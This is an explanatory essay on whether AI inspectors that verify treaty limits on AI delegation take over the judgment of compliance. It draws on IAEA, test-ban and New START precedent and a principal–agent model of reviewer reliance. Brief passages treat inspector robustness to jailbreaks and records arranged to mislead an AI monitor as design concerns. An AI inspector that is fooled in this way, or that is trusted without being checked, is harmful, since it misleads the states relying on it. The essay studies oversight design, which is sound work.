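# Does using AI inspectors to enforce limits on AI hand over the judgment of compliance?

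## What is an AI compliance inspector, and why is one proposed?

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines the records of a state, company or agency and reports whether it has followed a rule. The idea comes from research on verification, the study of how parties to an agreement can confirm that the others are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically because it detects violations. Many of the paper's examples concern AI chips and data centres. An AI inspector would read documents, logs and code, as officials and auditors do today.

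Some proposed agreements would limit how much authority states and companies may delegate to AI, partly out of a fear of gradual disempowerment (the loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over the roles that made those institutions depend on people). Such a rule, called a delegation limit, bars AI from making certain decisions, whether officially or in practice. Someone has to check that the parties comply, and one candidate is an AI inspector, which is a peculiar choice because the rule is itself a limit on AI.

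### One inspection, from records to consequences

Two invented rival countries, Arden and Belmark, agree that AI may advise their ministries and AI companies on anything, but that a person must decide whether to detain a suspect and whether to release a new AI model. Each suspects the other of planning to cheat, because a ministry that lets AI decide works faster than one that waits for its officials. So the two governments build an AI inspector together and let it read both sides' internal records, including e-mails, minutes, sign-off forms and the logs of the AI systems in use.

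Using an AI inspector would break with past practice in arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the two states inspect each other. In agreements with many members, 26% of mechanisms rely on a body that the treaty sets up and 21% on an outside organisation. The figures have no category for non-human inspectors.

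The inspector next examines the records of a Belmark company that develops AI. This company, the inspected party, has released 400 models and updates over the past year.

An AI inspector first needs access, because it can only judge what it receives. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a proposal for automated checks against laws such as the EU's AI Act, requires that the input cover every aspect of a system that bears on compliance. If something is missing, the checking program may pass a system that breaks the law. Managers in the Belmark company who settled releases by telephone and filled in the forms afterwards would leave such a gap. The proposal also calls for inputs that someone can attest to, since some will come from untrusted sources.

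In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task along these lines. A verifier has to establish that a party's declarations are accurate and complete, and separately that the declared activity obeys the rules. A party can fail the second test by openly declaring something forbidden and hoping that the verifier overlooks it. Much current engineering helps only with the first task. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a computing cluster's traffic for later checks. The paper describes the output as raw evidence of compute use, which a judgment on compliance needs as its input. Arden could learn from such a tap how Belmark had used its chips, but not who had decided to release a model.

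The inspector produces a finding from the records, which is a statement of what the evidence shows. In this case, it finds that all 400 forms carry a manager's signature. On 388 of them, the manager signed less than a minute after the company's own AI system made its recommendation, and no manager departed from a recommendation all year. Anyone with the same files could repeat the count and get the same numbers.

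The next step is the verdict, the inspector's conclusion about whether the party has complied. In this example, the inspector concludes that AI in effect made these decisions and that the company broke the limit. Counting is not enough to reach that verdict, because the managers may have followed each model for weeks and needed only a moment at the end, or a minute may be too short for anyone. No agreement will settle every such point in advance, so whoever reaches the verdict must settle those that remain.

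An inspection system can be designed to reveal more or less of what it examines. *If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes an "Auditor" computer that analyses a small sample of an AI system's traffic inside a secure environment, with no restriction on the analysis. If the Auditor finds no problems, its only output is a signed message that the exchange complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduce the recorded output.

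A determination is the authoritative decision on compliance, from which consequences follow. Arden and Belmark leave it to a joint commission of diplomats. A published draft treaty on AI research, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX*, has a comparable arrangement. Auditors from an international agency work inside selected high-risk organisations, and their findings go to an Executive Council in reports that keep as much of the sensitive detail as possible confidential. The commission has formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. In the Belmark company, the managers had formal authority but the AI system had real authority, because its recommendation prevailed every time.

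For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification, through focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of the suspect's computing clusters or partial penalties. For a serious violation, their options include sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack, though ideally the threat of attack would deter violations and never be carried out.

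Reviewers who have the right to reverse a verdict but lack the information, time, skill or incentive to do so provide oversight in name only. Meaningful review requires that a person can form an independent view of the case and act on it. If the commission receives the verdict without the files, do people still judge compliance, or has the agreement delegated that judgment to AI while forbidding delegation elsewhere? Could any feasible form of review change the answer?

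### Volume and secrecy

People could do the reading, and there are proposals for human inspection of whole laboratories, but two difficulties make AI attractive.

One reason for using AI inspectors is the amount of material to check. Suppose Belmark's ministries record two million decisions a year that fall under the limit. At ten minutes each, enough to look over a form, checking them would take about 333,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 200 inspectors. If the inspectors must also read the e-mails and system logs around each decision, and each check takes an hour, the number rises to about 1,200. Scher and Thiergart count the extra labour AI provides as a benefit separate from secrecy. Their example is a trusted model that searches surveillance video from data centres for violations.

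Sampling weakens the argument when breaches are common, but not when they are rare. If AI unlawfully makes one in twenty of Belmark's decisions, a random sample of 100 files will include at least one unlawful decision 99.4% of the time. If AI unlawfully made only twenty of the two million decisions, even a sample of 100,000 files would miss all twenty more than a third of the time. A few unlawful detentions could matter a great deal, and to find them somebody has to read nearly every file.

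The other difficulty, that inspections expose secrets, has a longer history. An article in War on the Rocks on verifiable limits for AI cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections to verify. Inspecting the files of an AI company or an interior ministry would raise the same fear, since a foreign official who read them would learn trade secrets or state secrets and take them home.

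Baker and colleagues point out that operators can wipe an AI system's memory of confidential information, which nobody can do to a person. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, similarly contrasts human inspectors, who notice a great deal and recall it later, with computer code, which engineers can design to retain and transmit only what the job requires. He adds that all parties can examine code down to the byte. That is true of a conventional program, but it is less reassuring for an AI inspector, whose judgment depends on billions of learned numerical weights. The parties can confirm that these are the weights they agreed on, but they cannot tell from reading them how the system will judge a case.

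The forgetting also has to happen somewhere neither side can tamper with. The usual proposal is a secure enclave (or trusted execution environment), a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data outsiders cannot read. Baker and colleagues describe how this technique, known in the industry as confidential computing, works. The parties first check the program's code. They then share their data in encrypted form and give access only to that program on specific hardware. The hardware runs the program faithfully and without leaks, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from the approved program. Belmark would supply its files, Arden might supply test questions it wants to keep secret, and the program would output a short message.

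Neither state could assume the protection would hold. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not count on current versions to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them.

### What researchers have proposed

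Baker and colleagues compare hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors as ways to check the records once they are in the enclave. A hard-coded test is software whose analysis is specified entirely in advance. Both sides can read it beforehand, but its developers may struggle to anticipate everything it needs to catch. For example, a test that flagged every signature within sixty seconds of the AI system's recommendation would catch the Belmark company once, but its managers would then learn to wait two minutes.

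Human auditors can adapt, because they can look at an intermediate result and design the next test around it. But each result also discloses some of Belmark's confidential information to a foreigner. Baker and colleagues would limit the damage by keeping the results small, and they mention that auditors might even volunteer for physical isolation. In their account, an auditor could receive only a yes or no on compliance, a pointer to the declarations that deserve a closer look, or unlimited intermediate results.

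AI auditors would adapt in the same way and could then lose their memory of the case. Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, will be capable and reliable enough for the work, and they expect logistical and cybersecurity problems with deployment. In their technical appendices, they use hard-coded tests, conservatively assuming that auditors, whether human or AI, may be unavailable.

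The doubt about capability may soon be outdated, since AI systems were already improving fast at long software and research tasks when the working paper appeared in 2025. But progress on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that an AI inspector would be reliable against a company that prepares its records to deceive it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest an AI inspector for a narrower problem. To find out what a rival's AI model can do, an evaluator may need to experiment on it repeatedly and train it further, with direct access to its weights. It is hard to trust a foreign government's employee with that access. The two countries might instead build an "evaluations bot" together, a system that both trust to carry out the procedure. This is an example of what they call "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which AI does substantial work on sensitive data and releases only a non-sensitive result. In November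 2024 they rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years.

They require the system to be competent, trustworthy and robust against adversarial attacks, including jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model ignore its rules. They also warn that a model capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy. The Arden–Belmark inspector would have to meet the same conditions and do more than an evaluations bot, which measures what a model can do. It would have to work out who decided what in an organisation from records that people could have written differently with an inspector in mind.

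Scher and Thiergart keep a role for people too. They also discuss a classifier that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs for prohibited content. Because the classifier will probably make mistakes, they consider it critical to have some check on the flagged cases, for example by human inspectors. A multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, could do the checking, though they concede that this may be difficult to arrange without leaking sensitive information.

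The same idea could serve any two organisations that want to deal with each other and keep their secrets. They would jointly hire a trusted AI intermediary and specify the questions it should answer. The intermediary would go through one side's data, request whatever seemed to be missing and write a report for both. Its operators would then delete the data. The report would answer the questions, describe how good the intermediary's access had been and note any signs that someone had tried to distort the result. An investor could learn that a firm was viable without seeing its detailed accounts. Such commercial uses would probably come first, because a treaty would need far higher reliability.

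### The state of the proposals in late 2026

Governments and companies took up verification in earnest in 2026. The May summit in Beijing led to talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks these talks among the summit's most important results, but warns that concerns over access and verification could unsettle them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that on 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

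The prototypes have mostly tested the enclave and left the inspector for later. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack reports that the participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes another OpenMined evaluation, of a Google model. Evaluators who test a model through the company's own interface give the company their questions in plain text, and companies almost never give evaluators the model's weights instead. OpenMined got round this by running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, inside a Google Cloud enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip, on prompts from the reserve set of a benchmark called AILuminate.

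That is real progress on confidentiality, but the program put questions to a model. It did not search a company's files and conclude that the company had broken a rule. A research prototype called Agentic Witnessing comes closer because its AI auditor examines private material inside the enclave. Other designs do not depend on chips that both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the parties evaluate random samples of the evidence in rooms without a network connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing anything else, in reserve until they mature.

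Estimates of the remaining work vary with the level of secrecy at stake. Harack, who builds on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), believes that a first stage could begin with existing technology and that a more robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches whose mechanisms vary in maturity, and write that arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. When that paper was published, no publicly known agreement between states used an AI inspector.

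## Who decides that a party has broken an agreement when people inspect?

In arms control today, governments rather than inspectors usually make the final decision on whether a state has broken an agreement, so merely replacing human inspectors with AI would not change who has formal authority. But human inspectors make judgments before any government votes, and how many they make depends on the treaty.

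### Nuclear safeguards: from the inspector to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, known as safeguards, to verify that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can find non-compliance by a majority of the governors present and voting.

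The Board's decision that a state has not complied is a determination, because consequences follow from it, though diplomats call it a "finding". The statute forbids the Director General and his staff to take instructions from any government, but this ban does not cover the governors, who vote for their states.

The process is close to automatic on paper, because the IAEA's statute uses the binding word "shall" at every step, as Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. But he adds that the member states have never tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance, and that the safeguards agreements with individual states leave the agency room to decide what counts and what to report. Findlay counts eight past cases of non-compliance, while a later paper from a Vienna research centre, VCDNP (2022), counts six. The difference is probably South Korea and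 Egypt, whose lapses reached the Board without leading to a formal determination.

The Director General also influences what the governors get to decide. The Board's rules require him to bring them any fact that may require their intervention, but a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) concludes that what he reports is largely at his discretion. Findlay describes how much this mattered in 2003, a year after Iran was accused of building undeclared nuclear plants. The Bush administration wanted the agency's staff (the Secretariat) to use the word "non-compliance" because it expected this to trigger a referral to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were trying to negotiate with Iran and preferred to wait.

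The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, consulted the agency's lawyers, who concluded that he could choose whether and when to report non-compliance, and whether to use the word at all. His report of 10 November 2003 referred to "breaches" instead, and the Board copied his language.

The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005. Its resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), based the finding on failures detailed in the November 2003 report, so the governors had known the relevant facts for 22 months. The resolution noted that Iran had since made good progress in correcting the breaches. It also deplored Iran's failure to restore a suspension of its enrichment work, though it described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. Iran's failure to restore the suspension is a likelier explanation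 of the timing than anything new about the old breaches.

Twenty-two states on the IAEA Board voted for the resolution, Venezuela voted against it and twelve abstained. Russia abstained, and its government complained of "ambiguous assessments" in the text (*Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution*, 2005). The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the vote the result of pressure by certain powers. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, was pleased that the Board had found Iran non-compliant while putting off the report to the Security Council (*U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, 2005). The Board sent that report in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not.

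Twenty years later the Board went through the same stages again. The Director General, now Rafael Grossi, had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. He could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's failures to cooperate constituted non-compliance. It found separately that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Iran's agreement allows the Board to act when the agency cannot rule out diversion, even if the governors do not believe that Iran is building a bomb.

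The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) names China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the opponents.

The statute required the Board to report the matter to the Security Council, but the Board again waited. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists June, September and November 2025 and March and June 2026 as the times the Board put off the report. The June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), recalled the previous year's determination but still did not report it to the Security Council. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran was refusing to let inspectors back into them. The IAEA had written to Tehran in January that, without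 declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had occurred (IAEA 2026).

On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after its determination, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An inspector can establish that she was not let in, but whether a bombing excuses this depends on what the obligation means.

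Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The four Western sponsors had called their own resolution "technical and balanced". Both camps wanted the authority of a technical judgment, although the governors were voting on how to respond to one. Russia and China can veto any Security Council action, so the report is unlikely to have much effect.

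The Iran case suggests that human judgment is a poor way to get speed or consistency. Governors may hesitate for good reasons, such as giving a state a chance to explain itself, which safeguards agreements oblige them to do. They may also be protecting an ally. Findlay observes that the Board reported two cases, Romania and Libya, to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council accordingly did nothing. An AI inspector could make the inspectors' work faster without shortening the Board's delays. If its verdict triggered the report automatically, it would remove those delays, but also the governors' opportunity to decide that negotiation was better.

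### The nuclear test ban: states keep the final judgment

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives its technical staff a smaller role in drawing conclusions. The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but most of its monitoring network already operates. The treaty text, published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for its entry into force, provides for 321 stations. Of these, 170 record tremors, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 listen for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 for sound in the oceans.

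An International Data Centre processes the recordings automatically, and human analysts then correct the results. The Centre issues bulletins of the events it has located and applies a standard filter to screen out those that look like earthquakes, mine blasts or other non-nuclear events. The bulletin gives a number for how far each event meets the filter's criteria. An event that is not screened out has not been shown to be a nuclear test.

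Under the treaty's protocol, these products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". The Centre can therefore report the size and location of a tremor, with its margin of error, and each government decides for itself whether a bomb caused it.

Such a clause would have little effect if governments received only the Centre's bulletins, but the treaty also gives every member access to the raw data. A government can ask the Centre to apply the government's own screening criteria instead of the standard ones, free of charge, and can have its own software installed there to calculate things the Centre does not. The results count as the government's product, not the Centre's. Member states must also approve the standard criteria, so the experts do not decide alone what to filter out.

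The arrangement suits some governments better than others. The United States has its own seismologists and satellites, and the treaty expressly allows states to use them. A small country with neither can ask the Centre for expert help, but will probably believe whatever the Centre's analysts tell it. It therefore has much less real authority over its conclusion than the United States does, though their formal authority is the same.

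The treaty encourages a government that suspects a test to ask for an explanation first. The state it asks has 48 hours to reply. The government can request an on-site inspection if its doubts persist, or without asking for an explanation at all. The suspected state then has 72 hours to explain the event to the Director-General. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 member states on the Executive Council vote for it.

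The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also restricts who may inspect. A team may have at most 40 people in the country at a time, except during drilling, and none may be nationals of the accusing or the accused state. The Director-General picks the inspectors from a list. Each state may reject names on that list in advance, but once notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. The inspectors' only purpose is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to collect facts that might help identify who was responsible.

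If Arden and Belmark copied the final-judgment clause word for word into their agreement, it would be less useful there. The secure enclave exists to keep Belmark's files from Arden, so Arden could not run its own filter over them. Arden would have the right to disagree with the AI inspector but little to base its disagreement on.

### The United States and Russia: mutual inspection and a joint commission

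The United States and Russia inspected each other without a technical body. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's bases. American inspectors could choose a deployed Russian missile and count its warheads. Russia could cover the warheads so that the inspectors didn't learn much about their design. The inspectors then reported to their own government, which drew its own conclusions about compliance. The INF Treaty of 1987, on shorter-range missiles, had required inspectors to keep their written reports factual and had allowed the inspected side to add comments.

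Disputes went to a joint commission, which New START called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Two delegations met in private, with no neutral chair and no way to outvote each other. They could clear up a misunderstanding or agree on a new procedure, but neither could make the other accept that it had broken the treaty. Russia complained for years that the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers in ways that Russian inspectors could not confirm, while the United States insisted that the conversions complied.

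In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, because it had refused inspections and refused to convene the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month. When the treaty expired in February 2026, no third party had ruled on either government's complaint. Each government had decided for itself whether the other was complying, using information from its own inspectors.

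In the Uppsala University data, when an agreement is between two states, they usually inspect each other, and treaty bodies and outside organisations appear mainly in agreements with many members. These institutions account for only 21% of all mechanisms in the dataset but conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which a party demands when it suspects a breach. They also tend to receive access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other look closely at particular items.

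There are only thirteen cases, the data end in 2015, and they record who inspects, not who decides. They are still relevant to the Arden–Belmark design, because a jointly built AI inspector would be something like a third party inside a bilateral agreement, an arrangement with almost no precedent. Arden's leaders would receive the conclusion of a system equally accountable to their rival, instead of hearing from their own officers, whom they appointed and can question.

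### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system removes all doubt, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. This was part of the dispute in the test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the negotiators wanted visits to some of the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the article describes each as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

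An expert could have calculated how likely a given number of inspections was to catch a secret test. Suppose that 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union were impossible to classify from a distance, that ten of them were secret tests, and that American inspectors picked sites at random. They would have had a 37% chance of reaching at least one of the tests with three visits, and a 68% chance with seven. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but a state that tested only once would be much harder to catch.

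After the calculation, a president still has to judge whether 37% is enough. That depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how strongly the risk of exposure would deter the Soviet leaders, and how bad it would be to have no treaty. Khrushchev also had to weigh the secrets that foreign visitors might take home. A government could reasonably want three inspections if it feared espionage more than cheating, or seven or more if it feared cheating more.

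Developers of AI inspectors would face the same choice. They must set a threshold for reporting a breach, either as an explicit number or through the examples they use to train the system. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but produces more false accusations. In 1963 two heads of government argued in public about the equivalent setting. With an AI inspector, an engineer might choose it in an afternoon, and the diplomats might never learn that there was a choice to make.

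### When states accuse the inspectors of judging

States have objected before that technical staff were taking over decisions that belonged to governments. The longest of these disputes is about what the IAEA is supposed to verify. One reading of the safeguards agreements is that inspectors only check that none of the nuclear material a state has declared is missing. A wider reading also requires them to look for material and plants that the state has kept secret.

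The wider reading gained support after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1995 the Director General asked the Board to endorse a system that would also give assurance about undeclared activities. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) describes the debate that followed. The United States, Australia and Japan supported the proposal. Several members resisted it, including Cuba, whose governor argued that the agreements existed to detect the diversion of material.

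Different readings of an agreement can lead to opposite verdicts without any dispute over the measurements. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) argues that the agency could lawfully ask only whether Iran had diverted declared material. The Director General had just confirmed that Iran had not, so on this view it was in full compliance, even though the Board was treating it as a violator at the time.

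*New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), a second post on the same legal blog, argues that not even the Board may interpret the statute or set the agency's mandate. The agency's powers come from its founding documents, what states have specifically granted it, and practice that states generally accept. Under the statute, unresolved disputes over its meaning go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method.

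The agency's defenders answer that the Board has repeatedly confirmed the wider reading since 1992, and that the critics themselves recognise accepted practice as a source of authority. They also argue that inspectors who may look only at declared material will never find an undeclared plant, which is where a state that wants a bomb has good reason to build it. This practical argument seems to me the more important one for safeguards as a whole, although it does not settle what any particular state agreed to.

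The dispute returned in 2012 over the "state-level concept", the Secretariat's plan for tailoring inspections to each country. Inspectors had previously applied much the same checklist to every facility of a given type. Under the plan, analysts would consider everything the agency knew about a country, work out the routes by which that country could acquire material for a weapon, and concentrate inspections there.

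Russia led the objections. Its diplomats feared that the Secretariat would decide which countries deserved suspicion, based partly on intelligence from those countries' rivals, and they wanted member states to control the method. The Secretariat replied that uniform checklists directed effort to where the risk was low and made inspections predictable. In 2014 it assured the Board that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that it would use objective factors to distinguish one state from another.

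Russia's complaint had some merit even though the Board kept its vote on non-compliance. Governors can vote only on what reaches them, and they will receive fewer awkward reports about a country that analysts consider low-risk. The Secretariat also had a sound case for discretion, because a fixed checklist is easy to prepare for. An AI inspector choosing which of Belmark's two million decisions to examine closely would exercise the same kind of discretion. The member states could at least summon the Secretariat's officials and ask them to justify their priorities.

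### Five judgments

Deciding whether a party has complied involves at least five separate judgments, and an agreement can assign them to different people. In the case of Arden and Belmark they are:

1. Where to look. Someone chooses which ministries and companies to inspect, which files to open and which leads to drop.
2. What the evidence shows. Someone establishes that managers signed 388 forms within a minute of the AI system's recommendation, and that the recorded times are genuine.
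3. What the rule means. The agreement requires a person to decide on each release, and someone has to say whether a manager who signs that quickly has decided anything.
4. How much doubt is tolerable. If the evidence makes a breach 80% likely, someone has to say whether that is enough to accuse Belmark.
5. What to do. The joint commission can ask for an explanation, wait, negotiate or impose a penalty. If the AI inspector sends it only the words "complied" or "did not comply", this is the one judgment left to the diplomats.

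## When does relying on an inspector's finding hand over the decision?

When the joint commission makes only the last of the five judgments, choosing what to do, it still has formal authority over the determination. Whether it also keeps real authority depends on what it takes to decide something, on which there are two opposed views.

### The instrument view and the transfer view

On the instrument view, an AI inspector is a measuring device, and whoever uses its findings to rule on compliance keeps the authority to decide. Even if every government believes a seismograph's readings, it is still governments that decide whether a country has tested a bomb. Similarly, a judge who convicts on a DNA match has not handed the decision to the laboratory, because she had the right to decide, chose to trust the laboratory, can stop trusting it later, and must answer for the verdict.

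People who hold this view can add that ministers and judges personally establish very few of the facts behind their decisions. If relying on a report that one cannot check were delegation, most governments would have delegated many of their decisions to clerks, laboratories and translators. Constant agreement with an inspector is no sign of lost control either, since a commission may always follow an excellent inspector because it is always right. The US Justice Department made a similar argument about human advisers in a case that the Supreme Court decided in 2025, saying that the Constitution lets the government rely on non-binding advice from private actors.

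On the transfer view, authority passes to whoever produces the finding that others cannot or do not question. Suppose the delegates know nothing about a case except the AI inspector's report, and would have voted differently if the report had reached the opposite conclusion. Their vote then makes no difference to the outcome. A right to overrule the inspector is useful only to someone whose information about the case gives them a reason to use it.

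On this view, an AI inspector is also unlike a seismograph. People still decide what caused a tremor, and rival seismologists can read the same trace. An AI inspector that reports a breach has already decided what the rule means and how much doubt to accept, using files that the other side is not allowed to open. The freedom to stop trusting the inspector is of little use if nobody can tell when it is wrong, or if the officials who could have judged the evidence themselves have moved to other work.

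No author seems to apply the transfer view in full to AI inspectors, but its premises appear in existing sources. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argued that effective control over a decision depends on who has the information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an automated score can itself be a decision when others draw strongly on it. A critic of AI monitoring said in a 2026 online discussion that judging compliance takes interpretation as well as measurement.

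### Why a better inspector attracts less review

The economists Aghion and Tirole wanted to know why bosses so often approve what their subordinates propose. Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager. The agent looks into several projects and recommends one. The principal has formal authority and can always overrule him, but she can do so sensibly only if she has looked into the projects herself. Some projects are so bad that neither of them would choose a project without information.

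In the case of Arden and Belmark, the commission is the principal, the AI inspector is the agent, and the possible rulings on a case take the place of projects. Let E be the share of cases in which the commission's reviewers form their own view, and e the share in which the AI inspector reaches a verdict. The chance of one does not depend on the other, so a case can end in three ways:

- The reviewers have their own view, with probability E. They rule as they think best, whatever the AI inspector recommended.
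- The reviewers have no view but the AI inspector has reached a verdict, with probability (1 − E)e. The commission approves the verdict.
- Neither has an answer, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and nothing happens.

If E is 0.05 and e is 0.98, then out of 1,000 cases the reviewers settle 50, the AI inspector settles 931 (0.95 × 0.98 × 1,000), and 19 stay open. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI inspector has real authority without formal authority in those 931 cases. This can happen even if the reviewers aren't lazy or timid, because someone who knows only the verdict would usually do worse by guessing against it.

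The principal also chooses how much to check. Let B be the value to the commission of ruling as it would with full knowledge of the case. Let a, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of that value it can expect when it simply follows the AI inspector. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a measures how closely the agent's aims match the principal's, and in its simplest version a is the probability that both would choose the same thing. An AI inspector need not want anything for a to fall below 1. Its developers may have set the threshold for reporting a breach where the commission would not, or it may read the rule differently, or make mistakes. Finally, let g(E) be the cost of checking a share E of the cases, which rises ever more steeply. The commission's expected payoff is

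E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − g(E)

Checking one more case gains the commission B, but it gives up e·a·B, which it could have expected without checking. The marginal gain from checking is therefore

B − e·a·B = (1 − ea)·B

and the commission keeps adding checks until the next one would cost more than this. The gain shrinks as e rises, and it shrinks as a rises. Take a = 0.9. If the AI inspector reaches a verdict in only half the cases, another check is worth 0.55 B. If it reaches a verdict in 98% of them, another check is worth 0.118 B, about a fifth as much.

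A formula for the cost shows what this does to the commission's behaviour. If checking a share E of the cases costs B × E², the best choice of E is (1 − ea)/2. With a still at 0.9, the cases divide as follows:

| AI inspector reaches a verdict in | Reviewers settle | AI inspector settles | Nobody settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 80% of cases | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| 98% of cases | 6% | 92% | 2% |

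As the AI inspector improves, it settles more cases because it has an answer more often and because reviewers respond by checking less. If reviewers had still formed their own view in 28% of cases, the best AI inspector in the table would have settled 71% of all cases. Their sensible decision to spend less time on review raises that to 92%. The cost formula is only an example, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

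The calculation assumes the commission knows a, but the commission learns about a mainly by checking. At a = 0.9, about 93 of the 931 cases the AI inspector settles would end differently than a fully informed commission would have ruled. Suppose companies then learn to arrange their records to suit the AI inspector, and a drops to 0.7. Checking is now worth 0.314 B, nearly three times as much as before. But reviewers who check one case in twenty may not notice the drop for a long time, and until they do, they have no reason to check more.

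Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that give the agent still more real authority. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each check. If a decision is urgent, she checks it only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't check at all. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others. A treaty commission that must answer quickly on thousands of cases would face at least the first two conditions.

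Rivalry can reduce reliance on the inspector because, as Aghion and Tirole note, principals with conflicting interests may each have more reason to become informed. If the AI inspector accuses a Belmark company, Belmark's delegates will examine the accusation closely, and their government can obtain the company's files. Arden's delegates would be just as keen to examine a verdict that the company had complied, but the secure enclave keeps those files from them. The AI inspector would therefore have the most real authority over acquittals, which are also the verdicts least likely to be argued over in public.

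The model fits a treaty less well in other respects. Its principal approves the agent's proposal because she expects a better outcome than if she did nothing. That may not hold for an accusation between rival states, where a mistake could end the agreement or start a conflict. Even a commission that believes everything its inspector reports can decline to act, as the IAEA's governors did for 22 months over Iran. That delay is the strongest evidence for the instrument view in the history of safeguards.

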